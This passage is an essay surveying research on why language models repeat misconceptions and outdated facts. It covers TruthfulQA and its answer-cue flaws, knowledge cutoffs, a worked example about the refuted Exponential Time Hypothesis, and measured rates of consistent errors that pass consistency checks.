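Post-training, in which developers train a base model on example answers and people's ratings of its answers, has a clearer effect. McKenzie and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which training on human ratings reversed the trend on common misconceptions, and the benchmark's creators found that base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) directly compares base and post-trained models. In English, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was truthful on 48% of the questions as a base model and 79% after post-training.

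In Basque, the same model went from 47% to only 50%. The researchers used another language model as the judge, and it agreed less with human judges in Basque, but a gap this large is unlikely to be all measurement error. Perhaps post-training corrections carry over poorly to languages that are rare in the training examples.

Post-training also depends on what the raters believe. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) cites research in which more than 90% of teachers endorsed "learning styles", the idea that pupils learn best when the teaching matches their preferred style, despite extensive evidence against it. If those teachers rated answers about teaching, training on their ratings would presumably strengthen the myth in the model.

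### Getting the right answer without the question

Much of the later work used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA instead of asking for free-form answers. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on this version without seeing the questions. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and the options include smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing, so neither can be the only right answer. Striking out such options and picking the odd one out was enough for most questions. When Turner built the tree, using a Gemini model to judge the options, it scored 66.6%.

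The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, 790 pairs in all. They also argued that models had probably not been exploiting the flaw much, because nearly all of them scored higher with two options than with the longer list. But a model that guessed some of the time would also do better on the new version, because random guessing scores 50% with two options and only about 22% on the old list.

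The new version also has clues in its answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations, and it picked out the correct ones with 68.9% accuracy. They also cite a small language model that reached 83% from the answers alone. Choosing correctly without the question isn't necessarily cheating. Correcting a myth often means saying "no", so negation is a fair clue to some extent, and anyone who knows that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis can choose between "it causes arthritis" and "it doesn't" without reading the question.

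But hedges and negations can mislead a probe. Namjoo and colleagues trained probes for several models on the TruthfulQA answers, then tested them on new pairs in which the false answer had the hedges and negations and the true one was a plain positive statement. The Llama 3.2 3B probe was right 27% of the time, well below chance. It had apparently learned, at least partly, how true answers in the benchmark are worded. After training on a cleaned set of 476 pairs, it reached 45%.

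None of this affects the 58% and 94% of 2021, which came from free answers judged by people.

### What newer models still get wrong

Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee (2025), in *KatotohananQA*, translated the two-option version into Filipino and tested seven models in both languages.

| Model | English | Filipino |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 90% |
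| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 57% |

In English, the best three models missed about 20 of the 790 questions each. Averaged over all seven models, accuracy was 100% on nutrition, 99% on conspiracy theories and 98% on health. It was lowest on a group of questions about similar things that are easy to mix up (70%), and also low on education (70%), misinformation (76%) and people who are easily mistaken for one another (80%). Most of the remaining errors are therefore not about famous myths.

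*Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven vaccine myths. All three models rejected every myth, including when the user wrote as a convinced believer.

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) tested 178 people in Spain and versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from May 2025 on 28 statements about autism. It reports error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models. These figures are hard to trust because the people's results on the individual statements average out to an error rate of about 24%, and the paper gives no such breakdown for the models. Models may do worse on autistic people's social and emotional lives than on biomedical claims, as the paper suggests, but this study isn't good evidence for that.

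Koopman and Zuccon tested language models on 50 psychology myths. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each agreed with 8%, Llama 3.3 70B with 22% and GPT-4o with 24%. Two groups of people in an earlier study had agreed with 51% and 63%. Koopman and Zuccon also had each model write a passage explaining why a statement was a myth, then asked about the statement again with that passage in the prompt. Agreement fell to zero for every model except GPT-4o, which still agreed with 8%. They conclude that the models already had the knowledge to refute the myths. But some models follow whichever passage they are given, which weakens that conclusion. Passages written in favour of the myths raised agreement to 65% for Llama 3.3 and 51% for Gemini.

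In English, the strongest models of 2025 repeated very few well-known misconceptions. Apart from the doubtful autism results, these studies found no famous myth that such models still reliably repeat. Smaller models do worse, as do models tested in less widely used languages. When Calvo Figueras and colleagues asked base models in Basque what happens if you cut an earthworm in half, all the models answered that you get two earthworms. DeepSeek V3 scored 57% in Filipino, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its errors there may come from misunderstanding the question rather than repeating myths.

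Translated benchmarks also carry American misconceptions into other languages and leave local ones untested. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 leading models on 1,064 questions written from native sources in 11 language groups. They found that models with strong multilingual performance could still have much weaker knowledge of local culture. The questions test facts rather than myths, but a model that knows little about a culture probably also knows little of what has been written to correct that culture's misconceptions.

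*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that mainstream science dominates online material on technical questions, so imitation usually leads models to the mainstream answer. This doesn't protect them from misconceptions that specialists share, such as many teachers' belief in learning styles. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) classifies models' errors on questions about quantum field theory. The strongest models rarely misunderstand the physics, but they sometimes give a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question calls for. This isn't a popular misconception, because the textbook result is true in its own setting, but the models are similarly drawn to the familiar answer.

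### Where the concept gets difficult

An imitative falsehood has to be false, but some supposed myths are open to dispute. Koopman and Zuccon's list comes from a book on popular psychology, and the expected answer to every item is "false". Many well-informed people would defend some form of "Intelligence tests are biased against certain groups" and "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people", and "Dreams hold symbolic meaning" is barely a factual claim. A model could score 8% by reasonably disagreeing with the list on just four of the 50 items.

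Claims that hold only within a tradition can mislead a related-question check. Lin and colleagues count "Libras have friendly personalities" as false because it describes astrology rather than the world. That rule is sensible for a benchmark, but in ordinary conversation people often answer such questions from within the tradition without believing in it. Suppose a model says that Libras are friendly, and a tester then asks whether birth dates affect personality. If the model says no, the check would flag an error because the two answers contradict each other, although the model more likely took the first question to be about astrology. If it says yes, its answers agree, but they are better evidence of a false belief.

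Finally, the answer key can be wrong. McKenzie and colleagues point out that if the answers to a set of simple true/false questions were swapped, larger models would almost certainly score worse, since better models would give more of the true answers that the key marks as errors. Lin and colleagues had an outside researcher choose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with the key on 7. Lin and colleagues also marked as false 6% of the answers from the person who set the human baseline. They suspect that some of these disagreements were mistakes by the researcher or the baseline participant, and errors in a few per cent of the key would be too few to explain the trend they found in 2021.

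Models now score high enough that errors in a few per cent of the answer key matter a good deal. GPT-5 disagreed with the revised key on only about 2% of the questions in English, less often than the outside researcher disagreed with the original key. Either the key is more accurate than the researcher's early check suggested, or models have learned it, mistakes included, from published copies. If 5% of the key were wrong, a model that always chose the true answer would score 95%, so a score of 98% would be a sign of memorisation.

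## Conflicting and outdated facts in the training data

Reliable sources usually correct popular myths, so a model can learn the correction along with the myth. On other questions, apparently good sources give different answers. Sometimes the sources conflict, meaning they disagree about the same thing at the same time. Two local histories may give different founding years for a town, for example, and at least one of them must be wrong. In other cases a fact is stale, meaning it was true when people wrote most of the text about it but is no longer true. For example, thousands of pages may name a chief executive who resigned after they were published.

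Conflicting and outdated facts affect training in the same way. When a phrase such as "The company's chief executive is" has several continuations in the training data, the model learns to give each one some probability.

### What decides which version a model learns

Suppose 70% of the pages about a town give its founding year as 1912 and 30% give 1913. A model that reproduces those proportions assigns 1912 a probability of 70%, but at a sampling temperature of 0.2 it would answer 1912 about 99% of the time. If the right year is 1913, repeated sampling will almost never reveal the error, even though 30% of the pages are correct.

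How often a fact appears in the training text is a good predictor of whether a language model will learn it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. For each of 1,197 facts, the study counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. The correlation between the logarithm of that count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93 across 12 languages. In English, predicting that the model knows a fact if at least 108 documents mention both was correct for 82% of the facts. The study counted only documents that mention the right answer, so it doesn't show which version a model learns when the training text contains conflicting ones.

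Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested whether 31 models would still give a country's real capital when the question followed a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London". Larger models relied more on their memorised answers. Seventeen of the models also gave the memorised answer more often for countries that people write about more. This effect disappeared in two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, possibly because they trained on so much text that they learned even rare facts firmly.

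A model can also hold two versions of a fact in memory and give either one depending on the question's wording. Fouilhé and colleagues call this an intra-memory conflict. A rewording check is good at finding such errors because the answers differ. It is much less likely to find an error when one version clearly dominates, as 1912 did.

The source and style of a claim matter as well as its frequency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, cites research in which models trained on conflicting text followed the more formal and polished version. So a model might learn a false claim written in the style of an encyclopedia instead of a true one from a chat forum, even if both appear equally often.

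### Scattered errors and one false rule

Krestnikov's own experiments hold frequency, style and subject fixed, and vary only how the errors relate to each other. A program wrote 5,000 maths problems of four types (arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation) with step-by-step solutions in English. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. In one set of texts, each wrong solution had its own random mistake. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then trained small models, with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, from scratch on each set.

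Researchers usually test which version a model learned by comparing the probability it gives the right answer with the probability it gives one wrong answer. This comparison is misleading when errors take many forms. Suppose half the training text gives the right answer and the other half is split evenly among ten wrong ones. A model that merely copies these proportions gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer is then ten times as likely as any one wrong answer, although the model gives right and wrong answers equal probability overall. Krestnikov therefore calculated the right answer's share of the combined probability of the right answer and every wrong answer the program could have produced. A model that copies its training text scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

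| Model size (parameters) | Scattered errors: right answer beats one wrong answer | Scattered errors: right answer's share | One false rule: right answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

With scattered errors, the largest of these models assigned a probability of 59% to the right answer, so it favored the truth, but much less than the pairwise comparison suggests. The smaller models' low probabilities are at least partly due to the measure, since small models spread probability over answers that never appeared in their training text. A 3.5-million-parameter model trained on similar problems with no errors assigned a probability of only 64% to the right answer.

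With one false rule, the right answer's share was close to 50% at every size, so the models showed no preference for the truth. The last column covers only problems whose right and wrong solutions had the same length, because shorter text gets more probability. When the models wrote their own solutions, the largest ones solved 52.8% of test problems after training with scattered errors and 35.5% after training with a false rule.

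Results were similar for larger models, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters. The right answer's share was 54% to 57% with scattered errors and 49% to 51% with one false rule. Krestnikov also tried errors that varied from problem to problem but followed a learnable pattern, in which a digit in the problem determined the wrong answer. The right answer's share then fell to 43% to 45%. It still beat the wrong answer that the pattern selected, and it's unclear from the data whether the models had moved towards the false pattern or had just become less confident.

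Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text gave the original paragraph the higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs, about what guessing would give.

The explanation for all this is still uncertain. Krestnikov first argued that models favor the truth because it takes less information to describe than errors do, but the revised version of the paper withdraws the evidence for that. One withdrawn experiment compared a single false rule with two competing ones. With two rules, the right answer's win rate in pairs rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability stayed at 48%, so the whole improvement came from splitting the errors in two. The main result also has an exception. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution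 and left the rest correct, the right answer's share was 56% at 86 million parameters. All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and Krestnikov makes no claims about those.

### Why coherent errors are the hard case

Scattered errors split the probability among different wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most likely one even if most of the text is wrong. When Krestnikov gave each problem four different random errors for every correct solution, the right answer still held 36% of the probability. The other 64% was divided among at least four wrong answers, so each held at most 16% on average. Errors that follow one rule all add probability to the same wrong answer. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models gave the false answer more probability than the right one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, this rose to 90% of pairs.

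Coherent errors are also harder to find with related-question checks, as with the program that computed 3x instead of 2x. But a rule can be the same everywhere and still lead to contradictions. Suppose a model has learned to add 1 to every product. It passes a check that compares 3 × 4 with 4 × 3, because it answers 13 to both. But if a tester asks for 2 × 3 × 4 in two steps, the result depends on the order. Starting with 3 × 4 gives 13, and multiplying by 2 then gives 27. Starting with 2 × 3 gives 7, and multiplying by 4 then gives 29. The false rule fails this check because nobody designed it to be consistent with the rest of arithmetic.

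Outdated facts are usually consistent with one another. Lawmakers write the sections of an act to work together, and doctors base treatment plans on the guidelines of the day. A model trained on old text may therefore have learned an outdated answer along with the reasons for it and the conclusions people drew from it.

### Knowledge cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends, but developers often publish more than one date. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of its training data at July 2025. The training data therefore includes some text from the last five months, but the model's knowledge of that period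 is less extensive and reliable. Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026 with both dates at June 2026, so even a new model's knowledge is some months out of date.

The effective cutoff can be earlier still. Cheng, Marone and Weller (2024), in *Dated Data*, defined it separately for each source in the training text, such as Wikipedia, and estimated it by testing which dated version of that source best matched a model's knowledge. Effective cutoffs often differed greatly from the published ones. Cheng and colleagues found two reasons in public training sets. New collections of web pages contain a good deal of old material, and deduplication software often leaves several slightly different copies of the same page. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that many models also have several partial cutoffs, corresponding to different phases of training.

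Older values also tend to appear more often in the training data because people have had longer to write about them. Suppose a chief executive left three months before a model's training cutoff, after ten years in the job. If people wrote about the company at a steady rate, the old name would appear in 120 months of text and the new one in three, so only about 2% of the pages would give the right answer. The 2% figure overstates the problem, because articles also report the change itself, and a model can learn that a later report replaces an earlier one.

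Evidence is mixed on whether models usually give the old value when a fact has changed. *Set the Clock* (2024) tested models on questions whose answers changed between 2020 and 2023 and found that their answers came from a mix of years. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) arranged more than 20,000 medical guideline articles into series of successive versions. Models' accuracy on old recommendations was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones. One possible reason is that a question about a past recommendation requires a model to connect each version with its date. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the oldest text has the most influence.

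### How often models give superseded answers

Some errors concern facts that changed long before a model's training cutoff. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on 161 high-profile articles that journals had retracted before October 2023, well before the models' training data ended. The models read each article's title and abstract and answered whether it had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no for 82% of the articles, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B for 88%.

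All three models gave the same wrong answer for 125 of the 161 articles, compared with about 98 expected if their errors had been independent. The models rarely made the opposite mistake. When given the titles and abstracts of ordinary articles, they wrongly claimed a retraction 28 times and correctly denied one about 48,800 times. Since journals retract few papers, a model that knows nothing about a paper will nearly always be right if it answers "not retracted". Thelwall noticed that the models often justified a no by saying that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they may have relied on that text instead of what they had learned in training. Some of them might have done better with a different prompt.

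AI products similarly did worse on legal rules that had changed than on settled ones. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three products on 60 contract cases. On basic topics such as offer and acceptance, they were right 80% to 100% of the time. On ten cases about India's 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act and related rulings, GPT-5.2 got 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. The amendments were years old, so training cutoffs don't explain the errors. Older court decisions may have outnumbered newer ones in the training text, but the study had no access to the models' internals to check this. Each of the ten cases counts for 10 percentage points, so the differences between products mean little.

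Such measurements are rare. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) notes that most legal benchmarks treat the law as fixed and don't test whether a rule is still in force. Answer keys can also become outdated. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of Thai legal questions built from dated court decisions, warns that a score against today's law reflects both a model's reasoning skill and any changes lawmakers made after the ruling. The strongest models also gained the most from having the legal text in force, because they based their answers on whatever text they were given. Using the wrong version therefore does more harm as models improve.

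Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested whether models can drop an old medical rule when shown the new one. They collected 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines and gave each of 14 models the old recommendation along with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully applied it in only 77.9%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, recognised 90.8% of the changes and fully applied 58.5%. Where a new recommendation replaced an old one outright, Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% and fully applied 41.1%.

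Not all of these failures come from outdated knowledge. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's responses kept outdated content, and other common faults included missing qualifiers and recommendations of the wrong strength. Telling the model to prioritize the revised guidance lowered that figure to 4.3% but did not significantly raise the share of changes it fully applied. Two clinicians reviewed 300 responses in a sample weighted toward difficult cases. Of the 144 that applied a change incompletely, 61 were clinically wrong. Since the models had the new guidance in their prompts, these results are weak evidence of how often a model working from memory recommends a superseded treatment.

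*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes outdated cancer recommendations that models supported with evidence valid under earlier standards, which makes the errors harder to detect. If a tester asked why a recommended treatment was appropriate or which patients should have it, the answers could all fit the old guideline.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

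A 1999 conjecture in computer science, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026, is an extreme example of this. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition names three variables or their opposites, and at least one of the three must be true. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps.

Some algorithms solve 3-SAT with *n* variables in 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some *c* below 1. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, says that there is a constant *d* greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᵈⁿ steps. Researchers used ETH to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, put the number of such results at hundreds if not thousands.

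On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. For any constant *c* > 0, this eventually drops below *cn*, so the exponential time hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published a day later, gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies had a computer check a proof in the Lean language.

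Anthropic lists June 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so these models could not have learned about the refutation in training. The table gives invented answers from a model trained before October 2026 and working without web search. "Subexponential" means the exponent grows more slowly than the size of the problem.

| Check | Question | Model's answer | Right answer |
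|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Is the Exponential Time Hypothesis true? | Yes, very probably | No |
| Rewording | Is there a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps? | Yes, very probably | No |
| Negation | For every *c* > 0, however small, is there a 3-SAT algorithm that takes at most about 2ᶜⁿ steps? | Very probably not | Yes |
| Current status | Has anyone refuted the hypothesis? | No | Yes, in October 2026 |
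| Consequence | Is there a subexponential algorithm for Vertex Cover, which asks for the fewest nodes that touch every link in a network? | Very probably not | Yes |
| Consequence | Is there an algorithm for Cluster Editing that is subexponential in the number of changes to the network? | Very probably not | Yes |

All six answers are wrong, and they agree with each other. The last two are wrong because they rely on results that assumed the hypothesis. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover among the problems for which the refutation gives a subexponential algorithm. Cluster Editing asks whether a limited number of changes can turn a network into separate groups whose members all link to each other. Cao and Chen conjectured that it had a subexponential algorithm, and other researchers then showed that it had none if ETH was true. According to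 *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026), such an algorithm exists. A model trained before that paper appeared could cite a real published result to support its wrong answer.

Although all six answers are wrong, they are not all wrong for the same reason.

| Statement | In 2024 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has refuted the hypothesis | True | False |
| Most specialists believe the hypothesis | True | False |
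| The hypothesis is true | False | False |
| If the hypothesis is true, Vertex Cover has no subexponential algorithm | True | True |

"Nobody has refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH)" is a stale fact, because it was true when the training text was written. "ETH is true" was never true, since finding a proof doesn't change whether a mathematical claim is true. Experts did have good reasons to believe it. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a note from about two years earlier in which the computer scientist Bill Gasarch calls the hypothesis "widely believed". He mentions that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, but adds that this is not mathematical evidence. Adding a date fixes the stale fact, since "as of June 2026, nobody had refuted ETH" stays true, but it doesn't fix the claim that ETH is true.

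The same distinction applies to retracted papers. A statement that a journal has not withdrawn a paper can become outdated, whereas a finding based on a mistake may have been false from the start.

A model that repeats the belief in ETH is giving an imitative falsehood, but it had no better source to follow, as it would have for the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Textbooks and specialists gave the same answer as everyone else, and the people rating a model's answers during post-training would have too. A tester in 2024 with a carefully prepared answer key might well have marked it correct, because nobody had a reference that could show it was wrong.

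Timing programs on real puzzles could not have revealed the error either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm behind its main theorem tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of the kind Anthropic found offer no advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. So the false belief does very little harm to someone choosing software, whereas an outdated cancer treatment can harm a patient.

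Some answers that depended on the belief may still be right after it is corrected, because a result can hold even when the assumption behind it fails, as Lance Fortnow points out in his Computational Complexity post on the refutation. The refutation also gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the Travelling Salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out 3-SAT algorithms whose exponent is *n* raised to a fixed power below 1, such as *n*⁰·⁹⁹. They show that many of the old results still hold under this hypothesis with a tiny loss in the exponent, and the new algorithms are not fast enough to contradict it.

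A model trained in 2027 will probably have the refutation in its training data, along with decades of papers that treat ETH as a safe assumption. It might answer that ETH is false and still deny that Vertex Cover has a subexponential algorithm, even though the refutation provides one. A tester who asked about both would notice that something was wrong, but a model trained entirely before October 2026 would pass the same check.

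## How often answers that pass the checks are wrong

A model trained before October 2026 could answer six linked questions about the Exponential Time Hypothesis wrongly without contradicting itself. Several studies have measured how common consistent errors are on more ordinary questions. Their results differ widely, partly because some report the miss rate (the share of wrong answers that pass) and others report the residual error rate (the share of passing answers that are wrong). They also use different checks. Most repeat or rearrange a question, and hardly any ask about consequences, so their rates mostly describe answers that have passed fairly easy checks.

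### Consistent errors and model size

Tan and colleagues used a resampling check on trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Llama 3.1 70B compared the models' answers with the reference answers, and the researchers disagreed with one of the 300 verdicts they reviewed by hand.

The requirement that all 15 samples match the model's most likely answer is strict. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 95% of samples, all 15 will match it only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), so the test labels more than half of such errors as inconsistent.

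The nine models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became rarer as model size increased, but consistent errors persisted, so the miss rate rises with size. For example, if a small model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, a larger one gets 100 wrong, and each makes 50 consistent errors, the miss rate is 12.5% for the small model and 50% for the larger one.

The study doesn't give a residual error rate, because Tan and colleagues drew the extra samples only for wrong answers. Calculating the rate would also require the number of right answers that stay the same across 15 samples.

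### A lower bound from three samples

Darshan and colleagues drew only three samples per question, but they report enough about each question set to put a lower bound on the residual error rate. They tested two models that write one token at a time, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and two diffusion models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. The questions came from TriviaQA; PopQA, which asks for simple facts about people and things; and HotpotQA, which often requires combining two facts.

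A question counted as wrong if none of the three samples contained the reference answer, and the error counted as repeated if at least two samples agreed. Between 16% and 77% of errors were repeated, depending on the model and the questions. This is the share of errors that a loose check would miss, since an answer can pass even when the third sample contradicts it.

Llama 3.1 8B got 29.1% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, and 66.5% of those errors repeated. Out of every 1,000 questions, that makes 291 errors, of which about 194 repeated. On the other 709 questions, at least one sample was right. If all 709 passed with the right answer, along with the 194 repeated errors, then 21% of the 903 passing answers were wrong.

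If the labels are correct, the true rate is at least that high. The calculation sets *k*, the share of right answers that pass, to its maximum of 1 in the formula for the residual error rate. But the three samples may all have differed on some of the 709 questions, in which case fewer right answers passed. On others, two samples may have agreed on a wrong answer, which would add to the errors that passed.

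The table shows the results of the same calculation for all four models. The last column uses a stricter test from the same paper, under which two answers count as the same only if each implies the other.

| Model and question set | Questions wrong | Errors that repeat (miss rate) | Passing answers that are wrong | Same, with the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 29.1% | 66.5% | at least 21% | at least 14% |
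| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 49.6% | 65.0% | at least 39% | at least 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 71.0% | 62.5% | at least 60% | at least 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 36.8% | 76.9% | at least 31% | at least 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 54.0% | 58.8% | at least 41% | at least 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 63.2% | 59.7% | at least 51% | at least 34% |
| LLaDA 8B, TriviaQA | 50.0% | 77.4% | at least 44% | at least 30% |
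| LLaDA 8B, PopQA | 61.9% | 65.1% | at least 51% | at least 24% |
| LLaDA 8B, HotpotQA | 72.2% | 69.9% | at least 64% | at least 53% |
| Dream 7B, TriviaQA | 49.5% | 30.3% | at least 23% | at least 17% |
| Dream 7B, PopQA | 61.0% | 16.4% | at least 20% | at least 9% |
| Dream 7B, HotpotQA | 75.5% | 28.5% | at least 47% | at least 26% |

Llama's miss rate is nearly the same on all three question sets, but the lower bound on its residual error rate nearly triples, from 21% to 60%, because it gets many more HotpotQA questions wrong. Dream's miss rate on HotpotQA is less than half of Llama's on TriviaQA, but at least 47% of Dream's passing answers there are wrong.

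Some of these errors may be mislabeled, but when Darshan and colleagues used automatic tools to re-examine 1,214 repeated errors by LLaDA, they found only six that were correct answers worded differently. Some repeated answers are not false statements. When asked about the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama answered three times that several cathedrals have that name and it couldn't tell which one was meant. The study counts this as a repeated error. Three samples per question are also few. On a small set of questions, using 18 samples instead changed the label of about one in five wrong answers.

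Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. Of the 347 questions that LLaDA and Dream both got wrong, LLaDA repeated its wrong answer on 248 and Dream on only 84. When asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. The correct answer is *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*. On PopQA, the fame of the subject didn't help predict which errors would repeat (AUROC 0.41, slightly worse than guessing).

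### Myths and medical exams

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They didn't have the models write answers, but counted the option with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as a model's choice. They varied the prompt and called a choice stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produced the same choice at least 80% of the time.

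Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, as expected from a benchmark of popular misconceptions. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. On Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, far more errors changed with the prompt, and many of them involved numbers. Wiki-FACTOR, which tests facts from Wikipedia, fell in between.

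The published averages also give a lower bound on how often unchanging choices are wrong. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose correctly on 39.3% of TruthfulQA questions, averaged over 50 versions of the prompt. Its choice changed at least once on 17.1% of the questions and never changed on the other 82.9%. Even if all of its correct choices were among the unchanging ones, it would still have made the same wrong choice every time on 43.5% of all questions. So at least about 53% of its unchanging choices were wrong.

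| Model and benchmark | Average accuracy | Choice never changed | Unchanging choices that are wrong | Wrong choices that never changed (miss rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 82.9% | at least 53% | at least 72% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Med-HALT | 34.6% | 69.0% | at least 50% | at least 53% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, TruthfulQA | 33.0% | 78.2% | at least 58% | at least 67% |
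| Llama 2 13B Chat, Med-HALT | 34.8% | 39.5% | at least 12% | at least 7% |

The two Llama models have almost the same accuracy on Med-HALT, but Llama 3's choices are much more stable. More than half of its wrong choices never changed, so the description of Med-HALT errors as mostly random doesn't fit this model. One question described a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, for whom amoxicillin is the safer drug. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, and kept that answer when the researchers shuffled the options. The base version made the same mistake but changed its answer after the shuffling, which would have warned a tester.

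The contrast between the two benchmarks comes partly from their different checks. For TruthfulQA, Ganesh and colleagues only reordered six sample questions and answers that came before the real question. For Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options, which was probably a harder check to pass, whatever the subject, because small models often favour particular positions in a list. For Wiki-FACTOR, they used automatic paraphrases and did not check whether these kept the original meaning.

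On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, about a third of the right answers also failed the checks. Models answered 25% to 30% of questions correctly but gave a stable right answer on only 15% to 20%. This puts *k* well below 1, so the residual error rates should be higher than the bounds in the table.

Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether four simple error detectors track correctness or consistency. The detectors used the probability of the chosen option, the spread of probability over all options, a comparison of internal activations, and the model's own assessment of its answer. For each of the 16 models, they compared average scores for right and wrong answers, and then for stable and unstable ones. With four detectors and three benchmarks, there were 12 comparisons of each type. Right and wrong answers differed significantly in six, and stable and unstable answers in 11. A statistically significant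 difference between averages doesn't show how well a detector sorts individual answers, and the researchers left out newer detectors. But the result fits what Tan and colleagues found, which is that every detector they tried did worse on consistent errors.

### Evidence from newer models

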